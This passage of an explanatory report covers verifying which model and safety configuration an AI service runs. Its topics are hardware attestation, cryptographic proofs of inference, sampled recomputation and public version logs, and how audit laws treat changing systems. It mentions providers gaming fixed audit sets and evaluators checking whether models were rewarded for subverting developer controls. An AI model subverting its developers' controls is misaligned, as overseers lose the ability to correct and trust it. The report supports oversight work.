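An attestation also covers only what the attested machine loads, and routers and safety filters often run on other machines. Claude Fable 5's classifier, for example, sends the requests it blocks to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic attested only the machines running the two models, a customer could verify which model produced each answer, but Anthropic could still weaken the classifier and let more requests through to Fable 5 without invalidating any signature. Attestation could support a claim about the service's refusals only if it also covered the classifier, the system prompt and the rule that sends blocked requests to Opus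 4.8.

And, like a matching hash, a valid report says nothing about whether the model is safe.

### Proving the computation itself

A provider can use cryptography to prove which model it is serving, without relying on a trustworthy chip. It first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one set of weights. With each answer, it can send a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from that prompt. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything else about the weights.

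The customer can't repeat billions of multiplications, so the proof has to be much easier to check than the computation. Many systems rely on the sumcheck protocol, which suits language models because most of their work consists of long sums. A tiny example shows how it works. Let

*g*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 3*x* + 2*xy*

and suppose the provider claims that the values of *g* add up to 12 over the four inputs where *x* and *y* are 0 or 1. The provider adds up over *y* only and sends the result, 8*x* + 2. The verifier checks that this line's values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 10, add up to 12. The verifier then picks a random *x*, say 7, where the line has the value 58. The provider must now show that *g*(7, 0) + *g*(7, 1) = 58, so it sends *g*(7, *y*), which is 14*y* + 22. The values at 0 and 1 are 22 and 36, as required. Finally the verifier picks a random *y*, say 4, where this line gives 78,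 and computes *g*(7, 4) directly. It is also 78, so the verifier accepts.

If the provider had claimed 13, it would have had to send a line other than 8*x* + 2. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false line almost certainly has the wrong value at a random *x*. The provider would then have to defend another false claim in the next round.

Nobody needs a protocol to add four numbers, but a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes only *n* rounds. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives the chance that a false claim survives as at most

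*nd* / |*F*|

where *d* is the highest power of any variable and |*F*| is how many values the verifier can choose from. With 30 rounds, *d* = 3 and Sable's 2¹²⁴ possible values, that chance is negligible. In a real proof the last step involves the weights, so the provider opens the commitment at just the point needed. A hash of the earlier messages replaces the verifier's random choices, so the provider can finish the proof alone and send it as a file.

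In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under fifteen minutes. Two systems from November 2026, FlashProve and Solberg's Sable, are much faster. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve as the work of Anthropic with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The zkLLM figures in the table come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

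| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token) |
| Proving time | 388 s for one run | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch |
| Size of proof | 183 kB | 135 MiB | 19 MB |
| Time to check | 2.4 s | 19 s on one processor core | 21 s on one thread |
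| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No | Yes |

Proving a response still takes far more computing time than generating it. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's overhead is 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving. FlashProve can prove 110 tokens per second on one H100, so a service with a million 1,024-token requests a day would need about 108 H100s running around the clock to prove them all.

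Each Sable proof also reveals a little of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them completely. A developer that needs to keep its weights secret therefore can't use Sable. It would suit a company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights, recompute the commitment and check that the host is serving the model it advertises.

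### Which model does the proof describe?

Sable and FlashProve both produce proofs for an integer version of the model. An exact proof needs a computation with only one correct result, and rounding in ordinary floating-point serving allows more than one.

The integer version of a model sometimes predicts a different next token from the original. In Solberg's test on Wikipedia text, the integer and 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit one at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token independently has a 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match throughout about once in a thousand times. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that FlashProve's developers scored 192 stored replies from ordinary serving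 and that none matched the integer model's top-ranked token at every position.

A provider that wants exact proofs therefore has to serve the integer model, and the auditor has to test that model. A refusal rate measured on the 16-bit weights may not hold for the integer version, for the same reasons as with any quantized copy. Serving the integer version looks practical, though. Solberg's engine generated text slightly faster than an ordinary 8-bit version when handling one request, and at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed when handling 32 at once. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored 1.4 and 1.6 points lower on MMLU than the originals.

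Proofs also differ in how much of the reply they cover. By default, FlashProve checks one generated token. An optional setting checks every token, but under a looser rule that allows some departures from the model's first choice. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cuts short still passes. A Sable proof covers every token, the sampling and the rule for when to stop. But the customer must see the whole input, so a provider with a secret system prompt couldn't use Sable even if the model's weights were public.

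FlashProve is a research prototype. Its developers used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol secure, but they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying TechCrunch, reports no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other laboratory.

### Proving only a sample

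A provider can avoid most of the work of proving a computation by proving only randomly chosen parts of it, as long as it commits to the whole computation before learning which parts are chosen. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies this idea to the layers of a model and tests it on models as large as Llama-2-70B, though it reports only one run at that size. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider reveals one path of neurons through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12, but the provider has to reveal some of the model's weights.

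Song's FlashProve-Next samples the ordinary floating-point computation, so the provider can leave its serving system unchanged. The provider commits to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and the proof checks each sampled step to within a tolerance for rounding. If a fraction *σ* of the computation is wrong, the chance that *k* random samples all miss it is

(1 − *σ*)ᵏ

A dishonest provider could keep generating proofs until it got a lucky sample, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. With *σ* = 0.5 and 105 samples, the chance that any attempt succeeds is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵, or 2⁻⁴¹. The system takes 105 samples from each of three pools.

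But at this default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and never fail. Song argues that realistic ways of cheating affect much more than half, because sending a request to a smaller model makes practically every step wrong. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 691 samples from each pool and about 6.6 times as much work. The prototype is also far from commercial use, since proving one response from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took about 450 seconds of GPU time. The proof doesn't cover external safety classifiers, which would need their own commitments.

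### Recomputing a sample of answers

Somebody who holds the weights can check an answer by running the model again, without any cryptographic proof. Checking is faster than producing the answer because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them together instead of one by one.

In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider stores a summary of the model's activations with each answer. The summary takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kB for a 1,000-token answer. The checker recomputes the activations and compares them with the summary. In the paper's tests, this method detected every unauthorized change to the model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms.

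*DiFR* (2025) can check the model from its output tokens alone. The provider and the checker use the same random seed, so the checker can predict which token the correct model would have picked at each position and measure how far the answer departs from those predictions. Within 300 tokens, the method separated a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999. A version that compares compressed activations needed only two tokens. Black-box tests do much worse because they can't distinguish an unusual random choice from a changed model.

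Random checks of this kind can cover a large service with little computation. Suppose a provider sends 1% of its million daily answers to a cheaper model, and an auditor recomputes one answer in a thousand, chosen at random after the provider has sent them. The auditor would check ten of the substituted answers a day on average, and the chance of missing all of them is about 0.005%.

Song points out that the checker needs the weights, the full text of the context and the seed, and that a customer of a closed model never has all three. An auditor working on the provider's premises could have them, but would also be reading customers' conversations, including any hidden prompts. The provider would therefore need its customers' permission or a way to limit the sample to people who had agreed.

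The checker must tolerate small deviations because of rounding differences, and a dishonest provider can save money within that tolerance, for example by ignoring the parts of a long conversation that barely influence the next token. Song estimated how much computation this could save in a 4-billion-parameter model if the checker sees only the outputs of each step. Without exceeding the tolerance, the provider could skip at most 12–15% of the computation for contexts of about 4,000 tokens and 34–55% for contexts four to eight times longer.

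Deterministic inference removes the need for a tolerance. The serving software adds numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch, so repeating a request with the same seed on the same kind of system gives exactly the same tokens. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted this approach. It proposes a more selective method, which generates tokens at full speed, checks them with a deterministic pass, and goes back when the two disagree. Only requests that need determinism, such as audits and evaluations, would require the extra computation. That is sensible for an honest provider, but a dishonest one would learn from the setting which requests are likely to be audits or evaluations. Making all answers reproducible is therefore better for checking a provider's honesty.

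### From the audit to the service

Cryptography can also prove an audit's result. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a developer run a committed model on a test set and publish a proof of its outputs. Anyone could then check a benchmark score without seeing the weights. This is already affordable, since at FlashProve's speed, proving 3,000 answers of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 about eight hours.

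A correct proof of an audit can still mislead. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines protocols that certify a secret model's accuracy or fairness. Most of the existing security definitions cover only a fixed audit dataset, so a provider can satisfy them by engineering the training data to make the model behave well on that dataset and badly elsewhere. In one demonstration, a model correctly certified at over 99% accuracy on the audit data scored below 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution.

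Luck and colleagues respond with stricter definitions, under which a certificate must also support reliable conclusions about new data from the same distribution. They give a general template for protocols and prove that it meets these definitions.

If the provider commits to the weights before the auditor draws 3,000 dangerous requests at random, it can't have trained the model on that particular sample. If the model then has no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate for the pool. If the provider knew the requests beforehand, the model may have learned to refuse those 3,000, and the limit isn't valid for the pool. An auditor who retests m-1 after a change shouldn't rely only on the March requests, because the provider has now seen them. Mixing old and new requests would allow a comparison with March and show whether the model does better on the ones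 it may have trained on.

The proof of each answer, or the attestation report, must also refer to the same commitment to the model's weights as the audit. Otherwise the provider could certify one set of weights and serve another.

### Public logs of versions

Customers need a reliable place to look up the commitment or measurement for each model. Sable relies on a registry that publishes these values when a model comes out. Solberg requires that the server never supply them, since it could choose values that match whatever it is running. Anyone can check the registry's entries for an open-weight model by recomputing them, but someone who has seen the weights, such as the auditor, has to confirm the entries for a closed model.

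A public log, which anyone can read and the operator can only add to, makes such a registry harder to falsify. The operator combines the hashes of all entries in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash is left. Changing an old entry would change that last hash. The operator can show that an entry is in a log of a million by sending only about 20 hashes. Web browsers already rely on logs like this for the certificates that identify websites, and the attested endpoint of Cai and colleagues includes a check of its own certificate.

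Suppose the log for m-1 contained these entries:

| Date | Weights | Serving software | Reason for the change | Audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | *h* | *s* | First release | March report |
| 9 April | *h* | *s*′ | Fixed an image bug | None |
| 2 June | *h*′ | *s*′ | Further training | None |

From the log, a customer in September can see that the March report describes the weights used until June, and that nobody has audited the current ones. The customer could not have learned of the change from the name "m-1", which stayed the same throughout.

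The log records what the provider says it released, but not which version answered a particular request, so it has to be combined with attestation or proofs. It also works only if the operator shows everyone the same log. An operator could keep one log for auditors and another for the public, so customers or independent monitors need to compare the final hash they receive.

### Cost, secrecy and urgent repairs

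Providers may hesitate to adopt Cai and colleagues' design because they would have to not only pay for the hardware but also publish their serving software, which a leading developer may regard as a trade secret. An auditor could inspect the code privately and publish only its measurement, but customers would have to trust the auditor's assessment of the code.

If failures to produce a proof depended on hidden activations, someone could learn about the model by sending many requests and noting which ones came back without a proof, so FlashProve-Next has to keep these failures extremely rare. A public log would also show competitors how often a company changes its models.

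Urgent repairs are a harder problem. When OpenAI fixed the image bug in GPT-6 Sol and Luna three days after release, customers presumably wanted the repair at once. If the repair had changed the measured code and customers' software had accepted only the measurement from the release, the software would have rejected every answer after the fix. OpenAI would have had to wait for an auditor or ask customers to accept code that no outsider had examined. A new filter against a dangerous jailbreak raises the same problem, and delaying it could do more harm.

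With separate measurements for the weights, the serving software and the filters, a provider could replace a filter within the hour and log the change, and customers could still verify that the weights were the ones the auditor tested.

Providers may also find proofs useful. A host accused of secretly switching to a cheaper model could show that it hadn't. According to UA.News, a software developer could also prove that an advanced cybersecurity model had checked its code for vulnerabilities. Customers might pay for such proofs on a few important answers, even if proving every answer remains too expensive.

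## How do laws and audit schemes treat systems that change?

A public log could show a customer in September that the March report no longer describes m-1, but it would not require anyone to test the model again. Any duty to retest comes from a law or the terms of a certificate. Some rules end an assessment after a fixed term, while others end it after a substantial change to the system or a change outside a plan agreed beforehand. Many assessments have no such rule, so people can cite them indefinitely.

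### One year at a time

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose between job applicants or candidates for promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bars employers from using such a tool if its most recent bias audit is more than a year old. An independent auditor calculates what share of each sex and ethnic group the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest share. In one of the department's examples, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, which gives women an "impact ratio" of 0.979.

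The audit remains usable for the full year even if the vendor replaces the model inside the tool the next day. The audit can also miss an earlier change, because auditors normally have to use records of how the tool treated real applicants, and those records can combine results from before and after an update. Suppose a tool screened 600 men and 600 women before an update and 200 of each after it. It selected half the men throughout, but its selection rate for women fell from 48% to 30%. Over the whole period it selected 348 of 800 women, or 43.5%, so the audit would report an impact ratio of 0.87. For the updated tool alone, the ratio is 0.60. US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so the pooled figure would hide such evidence about the updated tool.

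An auditor could avoid this by using only the records from after the update. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), allows this if the auditor explains the choice, but does not require it. Employers must publish the date of the audit and the date they began using the tool, but an applicant cannot learn from either date which version the auditor examined. The law sets no passing score and requires no particular action after a bad result, although the ordinary laws against discrimination still apply.

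Facchini objects that the one-year term assumes hosted models are more stable than they are. He wants regulators to tie new audits to changes in the model, and to require providers to announce those changes and label every API response with the version that produced it.

With a fixed term, the next audit falls due whether or not anyone notices or admits a change. This can be useful even for a tool that never changes, because the mix of applicants changes. A frozen model that treated last year's applicants evenly may not treat this year's evenly if more of them come from a university it scores too low.

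Illinois also requires a yearly audit, but of a different object. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, large developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the similar laws in California and New York have no such audit requirement.

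The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has followed the Act's rules on managing and disclosing catastrophic risks. The company must write, follow and publish procedures for assessing its models. The auditor's report covers internal controls and any material departures from the rules. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model.

An audit of a company's procedures can remain useful after the model changes. If a company followed its procedures well in January, that is some evidence about how it will handle a release in June, whereas a refusal rate measured in January may be no evidence about the June model. But the audit doesn't establish whether "m-latest" still refuses dangerous requests, and a company could pass by carefully following procedures that miss a serious fault.

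### When is a change substantial?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, education and border control, to carry out a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market and again after any substantial modification. The assessment checks the system against legal requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

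Article 3 of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter its intended purpose. If an unplanned change does neither, the first assessment remains in force.

None of this yet binds providers of hiring tools. The high-risk rules were due to apply to uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026, but the law firm Arthur Cox reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, the deadline is August 2028.

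The definition is partly circular, because the provider may have to run many of the tests in a new assessment to find out whether a change affects compliance. A software company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's hosted model is also responsible under the Act for judging changes that it may not know about. For example, the model's developer could retune a filter without telling customers. Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on applying the provisions on substantial modification, which could resolve some of these problems.

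The EU has separate rules for the general-purpose models that such products are built on. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can follow a voluntary code or show in another way that they comply, and the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats evaluation as continuing throughout a model's life, and its signatories recognize that they need to keep assessing whether their safeguards work.

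Each signatory gives the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. Under the code, the company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. Possible causes include further training, new tools, a serious incident, or evidence that the original tests were misleading. If the cause is a change the company made to the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. The company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

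Under this rule, an assessment expires when the argument for safety no longer holds, whether or not the model has changed. If somebody publishes a prompt that defeats all of a frozen model's refusals, that can be enough to require an update under the code. If only changes to the model triggered updates, the original assessment would stay in force indefinitely. The company usually decides whether its own justification still holds, which weakens the rule.

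California's SB 53 leaves even more to the developer. It requires a transparency report when a company releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that Illinois borrowed many of its core duties from California and New York. The Illinois Act uses the same phrase without defining it. The company's published procedures must describe how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to report.

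Ristea and Mavroudis describe SB 53 as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification. At least in the Illinois version, companies must justify changes to their safety procedures, not changes to their models. The report on a modified model must include the release date, the languages, the intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of the risk assessments and their results. It doesn't have to include a file hash or a description of the filters that were active during the tests. A company can meet the requirement with a system card, which may leave unclear which of the models on sale produced the scores, as happened with the GPT-5 card.

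### Changes agreed in advance

Medical regulators faced this problem earlier, with software that manufacturers want to keep retraining. If every retrained version of a program that reads X-rays needed new approval, hospitals might use an old and less accurate version for months. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In its guidance for AI devices, finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

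Suppose a company sells software that finds nodules on lung scans. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on images from new brands of scanner and release the new version to hospitals without another application, but only if that version still finds at least 92% of the nodules in a reserved set of scans. Finding broken ribs as well would be a new use, so the company would need a new application no matter how well the software performed.

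Similarly, the EU's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment. In the US, the FDA reviews the plan, but for most high-risk uses under the AI Act the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it can approve its own plan.

A plan for a hosted language model could allow the provider to replace a safety filter if the service passes a set test. The test would have to be much larger than the one in the March example, in which m-latest failed on 8 of 400 dangerous requests. Let *p* be the failure rate before the change and *δ* the largest increase that the plan tolerates. To have an 80% chance of passing an equally good filter, while passing one that is worse by *δ* only about 5% of the time, the assessor must send each version roughly

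*n* = 6.2 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²

requests. With *p* at 2% and *δ* at one percentage point, *n* is about 2,400. Automated tests of that size are affordable, though the provider should not know the requests beforehand, or it could tune the filter to them.

Plans work best for predictable kinds of change. A provider can't predict what the next jailbreak will be, but it can be fairly sure that there will be one and that the response will be a new filter or a stricter threshold. A change in what the model can do, such as access to a company's payment system, belongs outside the plan for the same reason that finding broken ribs does.

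### The certified version or the patched one

The US and Canadian governments use the FIPS 140 standard to certify cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and the certificate lists the exact version and operating systems tested. This is close to ideal for tying a claim to an identifiable object.

When a developer repairs a flaw in a certified module, the certificate doesn't cover the new version until the developer has had it added. Shorter procedures exist for changes that do not affect security and for fixes to publicly known vulnerabilities, but they still take time, and the queue for full certification has at times been longer than a year. Meanwhile, a government agency that must use certified encryption has to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. NIST, the US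 standards agency that helps run the scheme, regards encryption by an uncertified module as no protection at all, so the repaired module officially offers less protection than the flawed one.

Certifying only a small part of a system avoids some of these conflicts. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. The faulty code was outside the library's certified module, so users could install the patch and keep the benefit of the certificate. If the certificate had covered the whole library, installing the patch would have taken them out of compliance.

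Certifying every filter in a hosted AI service would recreate the worse version of this problem, because attackers would keep publishing new jailbreaks while fixes waited for assessment. The provider can change the endpoint at any time, which makes old test results unreliable but also lets it protect every user within hours. Someone who releases weights can publish a corrected file but can't make people stop using the old one. A hosted model that has been repaired since it was certified may therefore be safer than an unrepaired one whose certificate is still valid.

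The strength of this argument depends on how often repairs go wrong. Suppose a new jailbreak draws 50 dangerous answers a day from a service, and a reassessment takes three weeks. If the provider waits for the reassessment, users get 1,050 of these answers. If it installs a new filter at once, the filter stops them all, but there is a chance *r* that a fault in the new software disables another protection and lets through 500 other dangerous answers a day until the reassessment finds it. The expected number is then 10,500*r*, so installing the filter at once is better if *r* is below 10%. Testing the filter for a day first would let through 50 dangerous answers, and is worth it if it lowers *r* by more than about half a percentage point.

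The same freedom allows a provider to loosen a filter that customers dislike. An exception for urgent repairs could also become the usual route for all changes, since the provider decides what is urgent. A sensible rule would let the provider install a repair immediately but require it to log the change, tell the assessor the same day, and submit the new configuration for testing within a fixed number of weeks.

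### Assurance that lapses with the system

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that audit results lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Their proposal covers whole companies as well as models. An accurate audit of a company's best-known product can still mislead, because the company may also run internal research models, partner previews and less restricted versions for particular customers.

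The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The higher levels also handle changes to a system better.

| Level | Duration and access | What the auditor can establish about changes | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks, through an API, with several versions of the model and filters on or off | Very little beyond what the company discloses | $300,000–600,000 |
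| AAL-2 | Months, with some access to the model's internals, logs and staff | Whether the audited model is the deployed one | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to all models | Most material changes, through automated monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware attestation and unannounced inspections | Even changes that the company tries to hide | Several million dollars a year |

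Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates highly uncertain. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

An AAL-1 result is essentially a screening with some inside information. Brundage and colleagues' sample wording for such a result includes the length of the evaluation, the kind of access and only what the auditors found. They warn that such a conclusion has a "short half-life". At AAL-2, the auditor may develop a statistical signature of the audited model and check the deployed model against it, which rules out some kinds of substitution. But the auditor still assumes at this level that the company is not actively deceiving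 anyone.

For continuing assurance, Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors would examine management, safety culture and other slow-changing areas once or twice a year. A release, a training run or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would monitor the API continuously. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how customers access the model, and define what counts as a material change. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had completed a review.

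Other industries have rules for what happens after certification or approval. Companies with information-security certificates must maintain their controls between audits, and an aviation company must seek an amendment to its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. AI services change far more often than either, and AI auditing has had much less time than accounting to settle what counts as material. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger recertification.

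Full audits are too expensive to repeat after every change. If a provider adjusted a filter once a week, a $300,000 audit after each adjustment would cost more than $15 million a year. The scheme is affordable only if cheap monitoring handles most changes and the auditor can retest one part of the configuration at a time. Several contributors to the proposal work for organizations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organizations would get more work if such audits became normal. The proposal may still be right, but the case for expensive audits needs evidence that they find faults cheaper ones miss, and no audit at the two highest levels has yet produced any.

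### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies began giving outsiders more access in the autumn of 2026. In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord commits the companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The commitment is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to go further by letting evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access.

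Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. Several evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

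The later arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, looks stronger. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic gave up its right to block their reports. It can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR was the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access, which suggests that Accenture's access was narrower or had not yet begun. Evaluators at the lowest level still need permission to publish.

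OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November and presented them as fulfilling the White House accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, praises the choice of organizations but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. OpenAI gives the evaluators what it thinks each assessment needs, which can include checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff.

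In Apollo's part, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' controls and whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about doing so. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

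Both companies have started to carry out their promises, and Anthropic has gone further. It is less clear what the other four signatories have done. Evaluators inside a company are well placed to learn of a change before customers encounter it and to ask engineers why it was made. But none of the terms that UA.News and thezvi describe would make an evaluator's finding expire when the company changes the model. OpenAI's first assessments concern training and internal use, so they won't directly test the public endpoint. Apollo's reports would be more useful later if they identified the checkpoints by hash, because OpenAI could then prove that a released model is one Apollo examined, or an evaluator could check whether it is.

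Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening an assessment from a model to a system, and then to several systems working together, adds more and more sources of variation to the result. People who want to certify whole services will have to deal with that variation even if every company lets them work inside it.

### A new filter on unchanged weights

Suppose the provider of m-1 doesn't change the weights but adds a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, much as Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5. One customer's hiring software uses m-1 to sort applications. The rules differ on whether anyone has to repeat an assessment.

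| Rule | Would the new filter require a new assessment? |
| --- | --- |
| Local Law 144 | No. The hiring tool's bias audit remains usable until it is a year old |
| Illinois annual audit | No. The next audit takes place on its usual date |
| Transparency reports in California and Illinois | Probably not, unless the developer's own criteria count the change as a substantial modification of the model |
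| EU AI Act, for the hiring tool | Only if its provider had not planned for the change and it affects compliance or the tool's purpose |
| EU code, for m-1 | Probably no new model report, since a stronger safeguard supports the case for safety, but the developer should check that the filter works |
| A plan like the FDA's | No, if the plan allows new filters and this one passes the agreed test |
| A certificate like those under FIPS 140 | Yes if the certificate covers the filters, no if it covers only the weights |
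| Brundage and colleagues' live certificate | Probably a review, because the safety configuration is one of the conditions |

Brundage and colleagues give swapping a safety classifier as an example of a change that can make an audit out of date. By contrast, the laws on frontier models are written mainly about models, and a filter such as a safety classifier is separate software. A developer could reasonably read the laws as excluding filters, though legislators may not have meant that.

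Which tests need repeating depends on the claim. If the filter only blocks requests and everything else stays the same, it can't turn a refusal into a dangerous answer. If m-1 failed on 8 of 400 dangerous requests in the March test, the expected number of failures with the filter added can only stay the same or fall, so the old result is still a cautious estimate. This doesn't hold if the service passes blocked requests to another model, which might answer some of them.

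Claims about harmless requests have no such protection. The filter might mistake a toxicologist's application for a question about poisons and block it, and the hiring software might then record the applicant as unsuitable. If men and women apply from such fields in different proportions, the impact ratio also changes. The bias audit is the test that most needs repeating, but Local Law 144, the only rule in the table written specifically to measure bias in hiring, would let the employer rely on the old audit for the rest of the year. Under the AI Act, the need for a new assessment would depend on whether the hiring company had planned for such filters and knew that this one existed.

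If the provider replaces an old filter instead of adding a second one, the refusal result needs a new test too. The new filter may block every question about nerve agents but miss requests about explosives that the old one caught. An assessor with access to both configurations can send the same dangerous and harmless requests to each, and doesn't have to repeat the tests run on the weights alone.
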